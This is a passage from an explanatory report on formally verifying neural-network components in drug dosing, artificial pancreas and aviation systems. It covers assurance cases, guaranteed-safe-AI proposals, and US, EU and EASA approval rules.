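- It is an average over patients. Someone with a volume of 30 litres could get an overdose at every visit while the overall rate stayed below 5%.
- It is also an average over the calibration patients the hospital happened to collect. If many hospitals each used 99 patients, the true failure rate would be between about 2% and 9% in nine out of ten of them.
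- It covers one new score. Over 28 doses, a 5% chance each time could add up to a large risk. A hospital that wants a guarantee for the whole course should use each patient's largest error over the course as the score.

*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) applied the method to a simulated artificial pancreas. It tested whether an adolescent's glucose would stay below an upper bound for a day with two to five meals of varying size and time. The results carry 95% confidence, and the method reports a region of meal plans as "unknown" if the region becomes too small to settle. The confidence applies only to the simulator and does not measure how closely the simulator matches a real adolescent.

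### How far can world models carry a proof?

The dosing example needs a model of one drug in one patient. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using the same kind of argument for much more powerful AI systems. This approach also needs a model, a specification and a proof, but the model has to describe mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. It has to include both uncertainty with known probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities.

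Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already proposed a stronger form of the idea in *Provably safe systems*. They argued that building systems that provably meet their requirements is the only way to guarantee that artificial general intelligence is safe and controlled. They expected this approach to become feasible soon, with AI writing the proofs and helping researchers work out what networks compute.

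Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work in this direction through its Safeguarded AI programme. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes two main areas. The first is long-term, speculative work on theory and infrastructure that could extend what AI-assisted formal methods can do. In the second, ARIA pays teams to apply existing AI capabilities to important real problems. The stated aim is AI that people can trust in domains where a human now has to oversee every step.

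The programme's 2026 call on cybersecurity asked teams to build security-critical software, ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the call's premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", since a checker can reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. The paper describes one funded project, Keystone, involving researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. Keystone aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once, so that one customer cannot see another's queries or shut down the service. This verification requires a model of computers, which is far easier to write than a model of patients.

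Andrew Dickson argues against relying on world models in a 2024 post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He contrasts the proposal with the models structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge, which give useful tolerances but not the very strong proofs about physical behaviour that the proposal aims for. He thinks biology and human behaviour are too complex for models that could support such proofs, and gives the effects of DNA on the human body as one example.

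A reply to the post argued that this example was a straw man. A developer can often choose a requirement that takes much less knowledge of biology to prove. To stop a DNA synthesis machine from making a dangerous virus, for example, the developer could prove that it makes only sequences on an approved list. The proof would not require predicting what every other sequence does to the body, but someone would still have to decide which sequences are safe enough to approve.

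In a reply under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that people should design systems so that their safety can be verified. Programmers can write programs for which they can prove whether the program will stop. This avoids the halting problem, which critics of software verification often cite and which means that no program can decide this for every possible program. Omohundro also argues that stronger attackers will make proofs more necessary, while AI's growing mathematical ability makes them easier to produce. He concedes that the transition may involve "great hardship and loss of life".

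Attackers also make the modelling harder. For example, an engineer's model of a steel beam stops being reliable if someone tampers with how the steel is made. Some proponents therefore want world models to include the ways an attacker could break their assumptions, which makes the models even larger.

Events since 2024 support the proponents on how much effort proofs require. Anthropic's work on 123 software libraries took weeks, whereas verification on that scale used to take experts years. But this does not resolve Dickson's objection. Engineers build a processor to match a written description, so a formal model of it can be nearly exact. No such description exists for a patient, and writing proofs faster would not have corrected the glucose models that got the effect of insulin backwards.

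The dosing example gives each side some support. The safety argument depends only on a minimum volume, a bound on the sensor error, and the concentration falling between injections, all of which a hospital can test. A proof that the treatment cures the infection would need a model of the infection, the immune system and how bacteria become resistant, and Dickson's objection to such a proof is much harder to answer.

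Experts were split on this kind of research even before the recent advances. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked about priorities for AI reliability and security research, and experts disagreed most about "building verifiable and robust AI architectures". The variance of their ratings was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for the chance of progress, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 for monitoring AI agents. Only 12 experts rated the area, and it is broader than formal verification.

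## Judging the evidence for approval and use

A regulator or hospital committee usually receives a proof alongside test results, trial data and software records. An assurance case shows how they fit together. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies a claim about a system in a given environment. The paper notes that 2014 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests an assurance case for infusion pumps.

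### An assurance case for the dosing system

Suppose the hospital wants to use the original dosing network (first weight 45) with a sensor that can be off by 2 mg/L. A guard outputs the smaller of the network's dose and 1900 − 50m, where m is the reading, and a clinician handles readings above 38. The main claim is that the system treats patients effectively without taking their concentration above 40 mg/L. It is meant to follow from seven smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions.

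| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Levels up to 40 mg/L are safe, and treatment needs at least 20 | Published studies, clinicians' review | The studies' patients resemble the hospital's |
| No dose from the guard exceeds 1900 − 50m | Proof about the guard's compiled code | The processor matches its formal model |
| Doses within that limit keep every patient at or below 40 | Proof by induction over repeated doses | Sensor error of at most 2 mg/L, volume of at least 50 litres, no other source of the drug |
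| Every dose brings the patient to at least 20 | Proof about the network and guard together | The same sensor error, volume of at most 67 litres |
| The pump gives only doses from the verified software | Software checks, inspection of the connections | Nobody alters the device later |
| Patients kept at these levels recover | Clinical trial | Later patients resemble those in the trial |
| The system notices when an assumption fails | Monitoring records, laboratory tests | Staff respond to alarms |

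The network's proof supports only the claim about the minimum dose, because the network alone breaks the stricter limit at some readings. If that proof were wrong, the guard would still prevent overdoses, but some patients might get too little of the drug.

The hospital also needs evidence for both ends of the volume range, because a patient whose volume is below 50 litres could get an overdose and one whose volume is above 67 litres could get too little.

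The trial cannot replace the guard's proof, because even if none of 300 trial patients had an overdose, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The trial is still needed because the proof does not cover infections.

### A case for an artificial pancreas

Bagheri and colleagues worked through part of a real case, for a network that predicts blood glucose in an artificial pancreas. They divided the controller into two parts and made a claim about each. The first claim is that the dosing algorithm is safe if the predictions are accurate, and the second is that the prediction component is safe and effective. They developed only the second claim in detail.

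A network that predicts glucose had a typical error of 3.03 mg/dL in ordinary tests, below the researchers' limit of 12 mg/dL. When they used a verifier to check it against requirements based on physiology, such as a limit on how fast the predicted glucose can change, it violated all of them.

The researchers narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some requirements held. One of these was that the predicted glucose should exceed 200 mg/dL half an hour after a meal of a certain size. The network met this requirement when every reading in the previous hour was exactly 180 mg/dL, but not when the readings could be anywhere from 180 to 183. A second, larger network met some requirements that the first one violated but failed one that the first one met. One proof for the larger network took 16 days.

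Bagheri and colleagues acknowledge this and write that doctors should help choose the thresholds. But a developer who adjusts a requirement until it can be proved has only described what the network already does. In the dosing example, the developer might set a cap of 1,400 mg because the network never recommends more.

Their case also shows how easily an argument can skip a step. They treat the translation from written requirements to formulas as exact but use the same formula for two different requirements. One is that injected insulin takes time to lower glucose. The other is that insulin in the blood peaks after a certain time, which no formula about predicted glucose can express.

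The training data came from 20 simulated patients, and only 0.11% of the readings showed low blood sugar, which is when extra insulin is most dangerous.

### Medical rules in the United States and Europe

Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from the rules for medical devices. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A dosing network would probably fail this condition, because a doctor can't tell from its weights why it recommended a dose. A proof that a 900 mg dose is within the limit would not help, because it does not explain why the network chose 900 mg. A system that sets a pump directly cannot qualify, because the exemption covers only software that advises clinicians.

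US law also allows a manufacturer to get future changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their effects. A developer could include a solver run in the protocol, so that no retrained network reaches patients without a new proof. Neither law requires or mentions formal proof. A developer can submit a proof as supporting evidence but should not expect it to replace tests or a trial.

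The European Union's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to verify and validate software according to the state of the art, and to evaluate the device clinically. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components of products among the high-risk uses, with robot-assisted surgery as an example.

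Neither law mentions formal proof. The AI Act requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developer defines in advance, so a developer with a proof will still need test results. As in the US, a change need not trigger a new assessment if the developer specified it at the first one.

The Act's timetable changed in 2026. The original text applied the high-risk rules to products such as medical devices from August 2027. The Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council gave final approval to the simplified rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A developer should take the date from the amended Act, since many guides still give the original date.

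### Aircraft rules

Proofs already count towards the approval of conventional aircraft software. In 2011 the standards body RTCA published DO-333, a supplement that explains how developers can use formal methods to meet the objectives of the main software standard. Developers could use the supplement for a guard written as ordinary code.

Rules for learned components are still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025, partly in response to the AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. As Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), public comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

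EASA has also published non-binding guidance in a series of concept papers. The latest draft, which EASA (2026) released in June, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation that may operate with no person present.

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarised what it expects from developers. It wants evidence proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It asks for verification, validation and robustness testing within a declared operating range, but the paper does not mention formal proof. EASA's framework sets objectives and lets developers choose their methods.

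The paper also discusses AI-based tools that aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. The same reasoning would favour a verifier, even one written by AI, if a small separate program can recheck its proofs.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly developing the industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines an early version. The developer first has to show that the trained network has no unintended behaviour, and later that the version running on the aircraft's hardware keeps the same properties. The standard addresses formal methods, and an episode of EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* video series explains their use. An industry standard helps with approval only where a regulator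 accepts it.

A more general standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It defines the properties to check, including stability and reachability. A developer can use it to justify a method, but following it does not mean a product is approved.

### What ForMuLA proposed

EASA's interest in proofs about neural networks goes back to ForMuLA, a joint project with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace that ended in April 2023. The project addressed a gap in the usual evidence for aircraft software. Reviewers normally check that tests have exercised every part of the code, but Cofer, who works at Collins, points out that tests of a neural network can easily reach 100% coverage without detecting unintended behaviour.

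The project's example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in aircraft equipment will last. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance, so nobody acts on it in flight. The partners used formal and statistical methods to check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity.

The report identified some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance" with objectives in EASA's concept paper, meaning that a developer could offer a proof as evidence that a network meets them. EASA also concluded that the tools had to scale better before developers could use them widely.

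Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe a bearing estimator of this kind in more detail in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. They wanted requirements that hold for all inputs, but to make the proofs feasible they checked only small regions around the points in their test data. They left for later work how well these local results represent the original requirements. For the dosing network, this would be like proving the limit near readings of 10, 20 and 30 mg/L and hoping that it also holds at 15.

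The results contributed to a larger EASA research project, MLEAP, whose test cases included speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance and visual inspection. EASA used MLEAP's first findings in its 2024 concept paper and planned to use the final report when writing its AI rules.

In 2023 Cofer suggested two kinds of network that regulators could approve first. Ordinary testing, with some added information about the training data and design, might be enough for software whose failure would have only minor effects. For more critical uses, the network would need to have only a few numerical inputs with known ranges. The developer could then rule out unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. The invented dosing network would fit the second kind, but a network that reads camera images would not.

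### Approved products

Medical products with learned components are already on the market. Bagheri and colleagues list four artificial pancreas systems with US or European approval in 2022. One of them, Tandem's Control-IQ, predicts glucose with a simple linear regression. The researchers knew of only one earlier study that had verified a learned component of an artificial pancreas.

The networks with proofs in the earlier sections are prototypes, benchmarks and research demonstrations, and none is part of an approved product. A reviewer who receives a proof about a learned component may therefore not find an approved product to compare it with. Newcomb and Ochoa also found that the number of studies per year stayed steady between 2020 and 2025.

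### Questions for the developer

Each question below is meant to expose one way in which a proof can be correct and the claim about the patient still false.

| Question | How the claim can fail |
|---|---|
| What does the theorem state, in ordinary words? | It covers something else, such as only the drug that the system itself gave |
| Who set the thresholds, and when? | The developer adjusted them until the proof succeeded |
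| Would a system that always recommends 0 mg pass? | The requirement has no minimum dose |
| Does the proof cover the whole operating range? | It covers only regions near test data, or leaves out parts where the tool timed out |
| What happens to patients outside that range? | The network keeps recommending doses that no proof covers |
| Can a separate program recheck the proof? | The verifier has a bug |
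| Is the network in the device the one that the tool checked, with the same arithmetic? | Someone converted or replaced the file, or rounding changes the result |
| Can a dose reach the patient without passing the guard? | Staff can use a manual mode that bypasses it |
| Which patients and sensors did the developer measure? | The hospital's patients or sensors differ |
| What does the system do when an assumption fails? | It continues to give doses |
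| Do patients recover? | The doses are within the limits but do not cure the infection |

Clinicians can judge the answers to the first three questions without knowing how the proof works. The questions about the verifier and the device need an engineer, preferably one who did not work on the system. EASA's conference paper adds the question of what the system should not be used for, which developers seldom answer unprompted.

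A committee can also ask the developer to run the tool on a false requirement, such as a cap of 1,300 mg for the original network, and confirm that the tool does not report a proof.

### Changes that void the proof

The theorem about the old network remains true after a change, but it may no longer apply to the system in use.

| Change | What the developer has to redo | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
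| Retraining or editing the network | The network's proof and its rounding bound | The guard's proof and the induction |
| Converting the network to 16-bit numbers | The rounding bound and the check of the installed file | The proof about the original network in exact arithmetic |
| A new processor or compiler | The proofs about compiled code and the rounding bound | The proof in exact arithmetic and the induction |
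| A sensor that can be off by 3 mg/L | The limit, which becomes 1850 − 50m, and every proof that uses it | The evidence about patients' volumes |
| A different group of patients | The evidence about volumes and the clinical trial | The proofs, for patients who fit their assumptions |
| New evidence that 35 mg/L is toxic | The limit and every proof based on 40 mg/L | The evidence about volumes and the sensor |

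New training data alone do not affect the proof, because the weights stay the same until someone retrains the network. But the data may show that one of the proof's assumptions is wrong. If new records include patients with a volume of 45 litres, the hospital should stop using the system for such patients until the developer has proved a lower limit.

Some systems keep learning while in use, so their weights can change after every patient. A proof about such a network could be out of date by the next dose. The developer can freeze the weights between approved updates and run the solver on each new version, as part of a change plan agreed with the regulator.
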